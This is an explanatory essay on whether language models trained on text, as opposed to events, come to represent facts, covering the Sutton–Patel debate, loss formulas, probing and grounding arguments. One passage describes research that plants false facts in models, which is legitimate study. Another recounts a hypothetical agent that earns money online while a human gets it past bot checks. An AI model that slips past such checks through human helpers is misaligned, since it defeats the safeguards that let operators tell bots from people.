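# Learning from Text and Learning from Events: How Prediction, the Senses and Action Shape What a System Takes to Be Fact

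## What it means to learn by predicting text or events

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Most of what it learns comes from predicting text. Engineers show it passages that people wrote and adjust it to give the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a higher probability. A rat instead learns to anticipate sights, smells and the results of its own movements. Some machines learn more like a rat does. A video model predicts coming frames, and a robot may predict what its camera will show after its arm moves. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and neuroscience have not settled whether learning from text rather than events changes what a system takes to be true of the world.

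### The exchange between Sutton and Patel

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn from the wrong thing (Patel, *Richard Sutton*, 2025). His main objection was that a language model does not acquire a model of the world by mimicking people who have one. In his view, it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

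Sutton tied this to ground truth, meaning something a learner can check itself against. A system that forecasts an event can wait to see whether it was right. For a system that learns from reward, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton saw neither kind of check for a language model in conversation, because there is "no definition of what the right thing to say is". He added that the model does not adjust when a user replies in an unexpected way.

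Patel answered that a model, when asked, will forecast a user's likely reply, and that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again, which looks like adjustment. He also said that next-token prediction is itself a prediction of what comes next, followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton disagreed because he sees the next token as what the model should say, which makes it an action, and the world's response to that action never enters the training. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said mathematics was different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

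Patel conceded more in a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He agreed that text prediction teaches a model what a human was likely to say. He cared about whether this helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards, and he thought it obviously does, since nobody could have trained a system to win olympiad medals by reward alone, starting from nothing. He drew an analogy to Go, where AlphaGo started from records of human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero, which did not use them, was better. He thought the debate over whether to call the human-derived starting point a "world model" was semantic.

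This is a good reply to the claim that language models are a dead end, but a weaker one to the claim about what they represent, because a model of human speech could be a useful starting point and still be only a model of human speech. A more direct answer to the second claim is that people often write down what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the example of a doctor's case notes in which a bat farmer comes in with a cough and then, after a blank, spikes a fever. The doctor only had to record the fever, but a system that must fill in the blank without seeing the answer has to anticipate the course of the disease. For that text, predicting the writer is nearly the same task as predicting the patient, except where the doctor missed something or wrote down a mistake.

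### Alexander's argument about levels

A cruder version of Sutton's view, common in public debate, is that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot understand anything. Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this confuses a training process with what it produces.

Alexander compares what shaped the human brain with what shapes a language model. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome cannot hold what differs between individuals and cultures, such as a mother's face or the vocabulary of a native language, and its space is too limited to be worth using for many things it could hold in theory, such as how to walk. Evolution supplied learning algorithms instead. Alexander takes the most powerful of these to be predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory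 input and changes its connections when the prediction fails. This process produces a world model, because someone who meets a tiger, for example, can best predict the coming sights and pains by knowing that tigers pounce. For a language model, AI companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensory input. People doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction or about predicting their next sensation, though evolution and predictive coding shaped the brains they use to do it. Likewise, Alexander says, there is no reason to expect a model's internal steps to look like a table of which token tends to follow which.

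He supports this with work at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model uses a way of counting, even though the task is purely token prediction. It tracks its position in the line along a curved, helix-like shape in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such shapes.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes the same logical point without the neuroscience. We can't conclude that a system fails to track truth just because its training did not aim at truth, since tracking truth may be a means to whatever the training did aim at. Alexander seems plainly right that we can't infer a system's method from its goal. His comparison of models to brains is weaker. It relies on predictive coding as an account of how brains learn, and even someone who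 accepts that account can raise the objection in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, an essay in Robert Long's newsletter, that people and models predict very different things. Brains predict sensations, motor commands and the state of the body. Alexander concedes that differences between people and models may follow from the particular prediction task each one had, which leaves open Sutton's question of what a text target, in particular, teaches.

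### Three kinds of training in one formula

Training on text goes as follows. Take the words "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of computation, in which later tokens receive information from earlier ones. From the final list at the last position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training program then looks up the token that really came next, "Louisiana", and computes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

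loss = −log p(y | c)

Here c is the context, y is the target, and p(y | c) is the probability the model gave to that target. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 for "Louisiana" gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This update pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability (0.2 in the first case and 0.99 in the second) and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to the probability that token had. The program repeats this for each token in a very large amount of text.

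The loss literally measures surprise, and during training that surprise changes the model, but it is surprise at text. Suppose a hundred passages open in the same way, and seventy continue with a true claim and thirty with a popular falsehood. If nothing in the opening tells the two groups apart, the model gets the lowest average loss (0.61) by giving the truth a probability of 0.7 and the falsehood 0.3. A model that gave the truth 0.99 and the falsehood 0.01 would do much worse, at 1.39. So the best possible text predictor reproduces how often people write each claim. This constrains what the model outputs, but we can infer little from it about what the model may represent internally.

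Sensory prediction uses the same formula. The context c is the stream of past images, sounds or other readings, together with the system's own movements if it has any, and the target y is the next reading. Readings such as pixel brightness vary continuously. If one assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, −log p(y | c) becomes the squared distance between the predicted and actual readings, plus a constant. Some systems predict an internal summary of the next image instead of the image, so the system partly determines its own target.

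Outcome training scores a forecast or an action by what happens in the world. For a forecast, the formula is again the same. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if it rains, the same as for "Louisiana". A common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (one if the event happened, zero if not). Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 80 per cent expects to do best by reporting 80 per cent.

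Learning to act requires a change to the loss, because no correct answer is supplied. The system picks an action a and receives a reward r, which measures how well the action turned out. In the simplest method the loss is −r log p(a | c), so the target is the system's own action, weighted by the reward.

Patel remarked that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He is right about the direction of learning. Suppose a model guesses a token at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if it guesses the token the person wrote, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then p, the probability of the right token. The step that raises p points in the same direction as the step that lowers −log p, but is p times as long. In text training, however, the guess does not affect what comes next, because the next context is always the person's own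 text. Sutton made this point in the interview when he said that tokens come at you and that predicting them does not influence them.

### Four differences that the dispute runs together

Sutton's complaints concern different properties of a learner, and these properties can vary separately.

Prediction tasks differ in their target, which may be a token, a sensor reading, an event or a reward, and in who or what produced that target. A sentence about a flood depends on what its writer noticed, remembered and had reason to write, whereas a camera records the flood without those steps, although a person may have chosen where to point it. Sutton's contrast between what people would say and what will happen is mostly about who or what produced the target. His phrase "no ground truth" is too strong if it refers to training, since there is a definite fact about which token came next. Text prediction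 does lack a check on whether the sentence was true.

A separate property is whether the learner's actions affect the target. This distinguishes passive learning, which uses data that others selected, from active learning, which uses data that the learner's own actions produced. An active learner can intervene by setting something itself and watching what follows.

Finally, systems differ in whether they keep learning while in use. Sutton's complaint about surprise concerns this difference and applies beyond text, since a video model with fixed parameters doesn't learn from an unexpected scene either. Engineers could in principle keep training a language model on every token it processes, though Patel reports hearing from researchers that the naive way of doing this works badly. Sutton cares about continued learning because he thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything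 in advance, down to the habits of the particular people it will work with. Patel shares this worry, and *Thoughts on AI progress* (Patel, 2025) describes laboratories trying to build in skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet before release. Released models do adapt within a conversation, but they lose that adaptation when the conversation ends.

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text and has had no further training. Post-training is any training after that. In one common form, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In another, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs.

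| System | Target | What produces the target | Do its actions affect the target? | Does learning continue in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Next token | People writing | No | Only within the current context |
| Post-trained language model | High ratings or correct results, on top of the base model's text | Human raters, checking programs, sometimes software environments | Yes, during post-training | Usually only within the current context |
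| Video predictor | Next frames, or a summary of them | The filmed scene, as someone chose to film it | No | Usually not |
| Robot that learns from its own attempts | Next readings, success at a task | Its surroundings, and a measure of success that designers chose | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Rat | Coming sensations and rewards | Its surroundings and its body | Yes | Yes |

A rat and a base model differ in every column. If the rat knows something about space that the model does not, we cannot tell from the comparison alone whether that knowledge comes from its senses, its movement or its lifelong learning. Comparing a video predictor with a base model is a better way to isolate the effect of the prediction target, since both learn passively and usually stop learning at release. The post-trained model is hard to classify because it began with text, yet its own actions have had consequences,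 if only inside what Patel, putting Sutton's case as strongly as he could, called playgrounds that humans furnished.

### What counts as a world model

Sutton and Patel's disagreement in the interview is partly over the term "world model", which they used differently. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. Sutton meant a transition model, which is a belief about what will happen if you do a certain thing, such as Patel's model of how he had travelled from California to Edmonton for the interview. This is close to the usual meaning in robotics and reinforcement learning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives that meaning as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the change depends on an agent's actions.

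Researchers who look inside language models often mean something weaker by "world model". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the current state of some part of the world. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images of a living room. As it processes an image, the network computes numbers called activations. These contain a world model if a simple function can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from them, and that position matches where the robot really is in the room. Place cells in the rat's hippocampus, whose activity corresponds to the animal's location, are a similar kind of representation.

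Li and colleagues add that the network has *learned* the world model only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. This condition matters for text because counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough map of countries and their capitals. Finding such a map inside a language model may therefore tell us more about text than about the model.

In what follows, a world model means internal states that represent the state of an environment, together with rules for how that state changes, including in response to action. This is closer to Sutton's sense of the term, and evidence that a network represents a state supports only the first part of this definition. The definition is consistent with Patel's objection that one should not define the term by the process one thinks necessary to build a world model, because it does not specify how a system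 must acquire its rules.

### Treating a claim as factual

A model may produce a sentence because it fits a speaker, a genre or a question. It treats a claim as factual when it relies on the claim across different questions, inferences and choices, not just where a speaker would say it. Whether a text-trained model can refer to things in the world at all is a further, philosophical question about grounding.

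The working definition of treating something as factual draws mostly on *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which planted false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models absorbed them. One of these was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. Getting a model to repeat this is easy. The harder tests asked it to write the code for a smart oven, to answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries that didn't mention the temperature, and to give a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A model can treat a claim as factual to a greater or lesser degree, and its answers can contradict one another. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a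 text that asserted it.

There are three ways of testing for it, and each has a known weakness.

One way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask about it in many forms, draw out its consequences and argue against it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, treats consistent answers across related questions as the sign of a belief, and finds that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. But a model's first answer can mislead if the model is playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to speak as people from the past, using 300 examples for each of fifteen characters. The model took on the character's identity in 98 per cent of answers to questions about who it was. But when the researchers supplied one of the character's outdated beliefs as the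 model's own statement and then challenged it, the model stood by the belief only 14 per cent of the time. It reasoned from such beliefs in about a third of cases.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a location or a truth value, from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, they record the model's activations on many true and false statements and find a direction that separates the two groups. The role-play training in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. This agrees with the results of the challenges, though the researchers acknowledge that their probe may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

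Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that was over 80 per cent accurate on simple facts but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had found something that went along with truth in the original sentences. Besides accuracy, they therefore ask that the readings be logically coherent, that the same method work across subjects, and that the model use the representation in producing its output. A probe cannot establish the last of these. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out the difference between what a probe can find and what the model uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still warn against concluding from probing alone that a model uses a representation. They also warn that low accuracy does not show that the information is absent.

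**Changing internal states.** To find out about use, researchers alter the activations and see whether behaviour follows. One method removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. If h is the activation and w the direction, the altered activation is

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4), which removes whatever the probe read from the first number. If the model then does worse at a task that depends on the property, it was probably using that information. Another method runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property and copies the relevant component from the first run into the second. If the second output shifts to match the first input, the component carried information that the model uses.

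These are the strongest of the three tests, but they are not decisive. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways an intervention can go wrong. It may leave some of the target information behind, or it may damage other information correlated with the target. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports results from two models that handle both images and text. In both models, probes on the full activations were at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer. Intervening on a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B, but in the part of BAGEL that interprets its input, intervening on one direction or a group of them had no selective effect, apparently because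 the information was entangled with the model's general ability to function.

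## Philosophical arguments about whether text can be about the world

A language model might give consistent answers about oven temperatures, hold the right figure in its activations and behave differently when researchers alter that figure. Whether any of its internal states are about ovens would still be an open question, because the model has processed the word "oven" in many sentences but has never had contact with an oven. Its states might be about ovens, about how people use the word, or about nothing until a person interprets them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem.

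### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up and finds more again. Someone who already speaks English might make progress as codebreakers do, by guessing that the definitions describe a familiar world. Harnad's harder case is a learner with no other language. The argument about that learner runs as follows:

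1. The learner has access only to symbols and to which symbols follow which.
2. A definition tells the learner what a symbol stands for only if the learner knows what the symbols in the definition stand for.
3. When the learner looks those symbols up, it gets only further definitions.
4. So the learner never finds out what any symbol stands for, and whatever meaning its output has comes from the people who read it.

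Harnad was criticising the AI of the time, programs that manipulated discrete symbols by explicit rules. He proposed tying a basic stock of words to the senses, so that someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. He still holds this view when it comes to language models. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, he describes verbal grounding as parasitic on direct sensorimotor grounding. In a later post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he accepts that a language model can explain a new word to someone whose basic words are grounded in the senses, but denies that the model has grounded any basic words itself.

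The step from premise 1 to the conclusion is the weak point. Premise 1 concerns what the learner can inspect, but its symbols may get their meaning from connections it cannot inspect. A submarine crew sees only sonar readings, but these are about the seabed because its shape produced them. Text has a connection of this kind, since people who had used ovens wrote much of what models learn about ovens. Harnad could reply that the crew knows what sonar is for, while the dictionary learner knows nothing comparable. Anyone who makes the objection must therefore explain how a connection that the learner cannot recognise gives meaning to the learner's own states.

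### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aimed a similar argument at systems that learn from large amounts of text. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in their place. The argument behind the story has four steps:

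1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. The octopus, like a model trained on text, receives only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of just one of the two things it relates.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. This version involves no prediction about performance and relies on the intuition that even perfect messages from the octopus would mean nothing in themselves.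 A reader who doesn't share that intuition can judge the argument only by its premises.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because expressions do bear traces of what they are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", which lists events in the order in which they happened, and note that people tend to place words for closely related things near each other. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that knowledge of the world doesn't require direct causal contact with the things known. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that anything one already knows can serve as evidence for further knowledge, just as well as sensory experience can. A learner can gain knowledge from text because writers have been recording what they know for centuries.

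This is convincing about how knowledge grows but less so about how it starts. Someone who learns from a book already understands most of the words in it, while the octopus understands none at first. Gomes and Shyam answer that people have no "immaculate" access to the world either, and that knowledge builds up from coordination problems at the roots of language. But the octopus took no part in solving those problems. Premise 3 still looks false as a general principle, because with enough messages the octopus could work out much about how things on the islands relate to one another. Bender and Koller's conclusion then depends on whether knowing how things relate is enough for meaning.

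### Why matching structure is too cheap

Suppose a model has three internal states that lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart. These distances have the same proportions as those between three towns 300, 400 and 500 kilometres apart. The same proportions also fit three chairs set 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, or three towns in another country, so the match alone doesn't show that the states represent the first three towns.

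With more states, accidental matches become less likely. An arrangement of ten thousand towns, for example, probably doesn't fit anything else on Earth. But the mathematician Max Newman found a deeper problem in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. If we pair the towns with any ten thousand objects, and define two objects as "close" when their partner towns are close, the objects match the structure perfectly by definition. We can prevent this by allowing only natural relations, such as physical distance, but then what the states represent no longer depends on structure alone.

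A representation also doesn't need to closely match what it represents. A badly drawn map of Paris may fit another city better and still be a map of Paris, because of who drew it and why. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so a simple mapping between a model's vectors for words and its vectors for images would not show that the words refer.

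A close match between a model and the world is still good evidence that the two are connected. If a text-trained model holds an accurate layout of thousands of cities, the most likely explanation is that the cities shaped what people wrote and the writing shaped the model. That explanation relies on causal history, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also use to explain reference.

### Five meanings of "grounding"

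Much of the disagreement about grounding comes from people using the word for different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Kind of grounding | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and experiences of sensing or moving | "Football" and the feel of kicking, the sight of a pitch |
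| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of an exchange | Asking someone to repeat a garbled remark |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | A medical program that looks up rules about infections |

They argue that only referential grounding escapes the circle of definitions in Harnad's dictionary. Each of the other kinds ties representations to more representations or assumes that some representations already have meaning. Harnad's own remedy has the same problem, because linking "football" to a remembered image of a pitch doesn't explain how the image comes to be about pitches. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. A text-trained model could grasp "and" as fully as anyone. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*,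 agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

The elimination is sound within its limits, but it is a little unfair to Harnad. Someone who recognises horses has more than an inner image, because real horses cause the recognition. This causal link from horses to the learner makes the recognition about horses, and the learner's senses are one way to have such a link.

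### A causal link and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of reference from philosophers who study how brain states come to be about things. The account's first element is information carried by a causal link. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, and neurons in the primary visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in a scene activate them.

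Such links are everywhere, since every effect carries information about its cause. Representations can be mistaken, but these links alone leave no room for error. For example, smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not a mistake about fire. By contrast, when people look at the Kanizsa triangle, an optical illusion, some of their edge-detecting neurons misrepresent the scene by firing where there is no edge.

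The account explains error using an idea of function from biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because past hearts kept their owners alive by pumping blood. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't why they persisted, so a heart that thumps without pumping is failing. Learning can select internal states in a similar way within one lifetime. On this view, an internal state represents something when it carries information about that thing, evolution or learning kept it for carrying that information, and the system uses it accordingly.

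Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023, revised it in June 2025 and published it in a journal in February 2026. In the published abstract, they state the causal and historical conditions and claim that language models can meet both without images or a body.

### Uranium and testimony

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. They learned the word from teachers, books and news reports, which go back to people who handled or measured the metal. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as a further link in this chain. A physicist's measurement affects what the physicist writes, the writing enters the training data, and training alters the model. The model's states acquired their meaning through people, but that meaning doesn't depend on someone reading the output, just as a student's thoughts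 about uranium don't depend on someone interpreting the student.

An obvious reply is that the student has touched other metals and lifted other heavy things, whereas everything in the model is second-hand. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. Whether it matters depends on what borrowing a word requires. If a causal chain only has to carry information, how the model's other words became connected to the world shouldn't affect whether its "uranium" refers to uranium. Saul Kripke, whose work made causal chains central to the theory of names, also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. It is far from clear that a base model intends anything.

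A photocopier passes on sentences about uranium, but nobody thinks its inner workings represent uranium. The testimony argument supplies the causal link between a language model and the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière need their condition about selection to distinguish the model from a photocopier.

### What training on preferences could add

Their most direct argument for selection concerns post-training. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever is more truthful. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the model on those choices. Let r₁ be the model's current probability of the preferred answer divided by its probability before this stage, and let r₂ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

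loss = log(1 + (r₂ / r₁)^β)

where β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. With β set to 1, the loss starts at 0.69, because both ratios are one. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

Training therefore strengthens internal states that help the model produce the preferred answers. The judges preferred those answers because they were true, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states have the function of tracking facts. The states can have this function even if the model makes many mistakes, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

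The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal stage of training decided whether a model's states were about anything, since base models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right to reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, and that even simple animals have states that are about things.

A more serious difficulty is that the loss depends only on which answer a judge preferred, not on the facts. A state that tracks the judges' beliefs does as well as one that tracks the truth when the judges are right, and better when they share a popular misconception. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges were trying to choose true answers, and that this purpose determines the state's function. But the model's parameters respond to the judges' choices, and appealing to what the judges had in mind brings back the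 human interpreter that the theory was supposed to do without. Training in which a program runs the model's code avoids part of this problem, because whether the code works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction can select for facts in limited domains. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so a model saves capacity if it represents the situation once and derives the descriptions from that. Their main example is a model trained on the moves of a board game, whose activations encode the positions of the pieces.

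### The Sensorigraph

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined a device called the Sensorigraph, which records human sensation and movement. A model trained to predict the recordings, the S-model, would have the greatest possible sensorimotor grounding, but they argued that it still would not automatically refer to anything in the world. The 2025 revision omits this thought experiment but still concludes that neither extra senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

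The case does separate the two kinds of grounding. One can imagine an S-model that memorises recordings and replays them, with no state that tracks the coconut behind a given sight and feel, so reference isn't automatic. But by Coelho Mollo and Millière's own conditions, an S-model would probably be better placed to refer than a text predictor. The causal link is shorter, since it runs from the coconut through an eye or a hand to the recording, without anyone deciding what to write down. There is also strong pressure to track the coconut, because a model can save capacity by representing it once and using that to predict how it looks from each side, how heavy it feels and what noise it makes when it lands. The same saving is supposed to give the board-game model states about the board.

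Their treatment of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, suggests how they might object. They doubt that CLIP refers, because its training sets no clear standard of success beyond matching correctly. But the board-game model's training also sets no standard beyond predicting the next move. If tracking the board counts toward reference because it is the efficient way to predict moves, then tracking what was in front of the camera should count too when it is the efficient way to match captions.

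The S-model mainly lacks action. It predicts other people's movements but never moves anything itself to see what happens. Action is central to Coelho Mollo and Millière's views on robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so they say that the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. In the 2026 post they contrast this with newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language, body position and action together. Some internal states in these systems persist because they help produce a particular result in the world.

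### "People say p" or "p"

Theories that tie content to function should let us determine whether a text predictor and an event predictor represent different things. Suppose that, for a hundred questions in some field, what people usually write is true for ninety and false for ten. A text predictor will be right about the text all hundred times if it relies on a state that tracks what people write, but only ninety times if it relies on a state that tracks the facts. An event predictor is scored on what happens, so it will be right ninety times with the first state and all hundred times with the second. Selection therefore favours the first state in the text predictor and the second in the event predictor. The content would be something like "people say p" in the text predictor and simply "p" in the event predictor.

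This simple version favours Sutton, but real text comes from many kinds of writer. Suppose that encyclopedias get all hundred answers right and that the ten errors occur only in forum posts. A text predictor then does best if it represents both the facts and the forum's errors, and uses the type of document to choose between them. The state that tracks the facts improves prediction because it tracks them, so its content could be "p" even though the loss measured only text. What a state represents would then depend on how the model splits these tasks among its states, which nobody can determine from the loss.

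An event predictor's content might also be about its measurements rather than the events themselves. A weather model scored against a rain gauge is rewarded for matching the gauge's reading, even when leaves block the gauge, so its content might be "the gauge will show rain". Similarly, an S-model's content might be "these sensations will come next".

Philosophers have long debated this kind of case using frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark things that move past them. Karen Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system responds to. Ruth Millikan holds that it represents food, because the rest of the frog uses the state to get fed. On Neander's view, a text model's states will tend to be about patterns of words, and a video predictor's about patterns of light. On Millikan's view, what a state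 represents depends on how later stages use it. In a base model, they use it to predict the next token, which again suggests that it represents "people say p". In an agent that acts on its answers and learns from the results, later stages may need the state to represent the facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once one treats these theories as scientific explanations. That is reasonable for frogs, since biologists can study the snapping without settling the question. It is harder to accept here, because the dispute is over whether the content is "people say p" or "p". In their 2026 post they add that a model's contents may be partly or wholly alien and may not match human concepts. If so, neither phrase would be a good translation.

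Function-based theories also make content depend on a system's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match a trained model's. They accept that its states would not be about anything, at least until it had some training of its own. Yet the two networks would give the same answers, probe readings and responses to interventions, so no test of the networks themselves could tell them apart.

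*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this sort of grounding is worth to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who decline to say whether grounded models understand anything. In a comment on the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak gives the example of a simple industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also select for guiding successful behaviour. The theory probably gives such a controller some very basic content. Referential grounding would then be easy to achieve, and a model could have it without treating any claim as factual.

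### Whether thought needs senses, evidence or a body

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers challenges the broader claim that thinking requires a capacity to sense. He argues that a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any such capacity, is possible. It could do arithmetic and logic, and it could reason as Descartes did that it must exist because it is thinking. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it cannot think.

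One reply is that the clearest examples of pure thought aren't about anything in the thinker's surroundings. A being's ability to prove there is no largest prime doesn't help it find out whether it is raining in Edmonton. So Chalmers has a good answer to people who say that all thought requires senses, but not to Harnad's question of how a word comes to stand for a thing. His argument also leaves it possible that some concepts, such as those of particular colours, need sensation, though people blind from birth know a surprising amount about colour.

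In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that a language model by itself doesn't believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda just because it gives that answer when asked. It returns the words most likely to follow in text of the kind it learned from. In his view, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world, since this is part of being able to tell truth from falsehood. He is more open to attributing beliefs to larger systems that contain a language model, such as a robot with a camera.

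Shanahan's standard is hard to apply to people with severe amnesia. Such a person may be unable to retain new evidence for more than a few minutes, but surely still believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan could say that the belief formed when the person was able to learn. But training also adjusts a language model's parameters in response to errors, so the lack of learning after release can't be what rules out belief. The relevant difference would have to be that the model's errors were about text. A released model can also revise its answers within a conversation when a search result contradicts them, much as the person with amnesia can for a few minutes.

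In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the capacity to learn from experience, and they argue that an agent without a body could have all four. They think prediction doesn't need grounding but motivation does, because an agent needs some outside source for ranking one state of affairs above another. Understanding causes requires acting in an environment with consistent rules and seeing what changes, but the environment can be digital. Learning from experience requires feedback on which states are better, which a digital environment can also supply.

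Their example is a language model with memory and tools that tries to earn a set amount of money online within a fixed time. It sells code fixes, compares what different kinds of work earn and puts more effort into whatever pays. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the agent past checks for bots, but contributes no ideas.

This case is less clear than it looks, because the agent uses the human's body whenever it needs one. More importantly, Ma and Narayanan's evidence that prediction doesn't need grounding is that language models imitate human writing well enough to pass the Turing test. This supports their claim only if such models lack grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. Ma and Narayanan also use "grounding" to mean more than a link between a state and a thing, because in their argument it has to supply values as well. These objections don't undermine their more modest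 conclusion that nothing in motivation, causal understanding or learning obviously requires a physical body, as opposed to an environment that responds. They grant that physical intuition may need a body, that intelligence will probably arise first in systems that have one, and that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

### What argument alone cannot settle

Several of the disputed premises are claims about how particular systems work. According to function-based theories, whether a text predictor represents "p" or "people say p" depends on whether it keeps facts separate from who asserts them. Researchers could look for a single internal state that encodes a fact both when the model processes an encyclopedia article and when it processes a forum post that denies the fact. They could then alter that state and see whether the model's inferences and choices also change in settings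 that resemble neither text. If they did, "p" would be the better description, whereas "people say p" would be better if the model stored facts separately for each kind of document.

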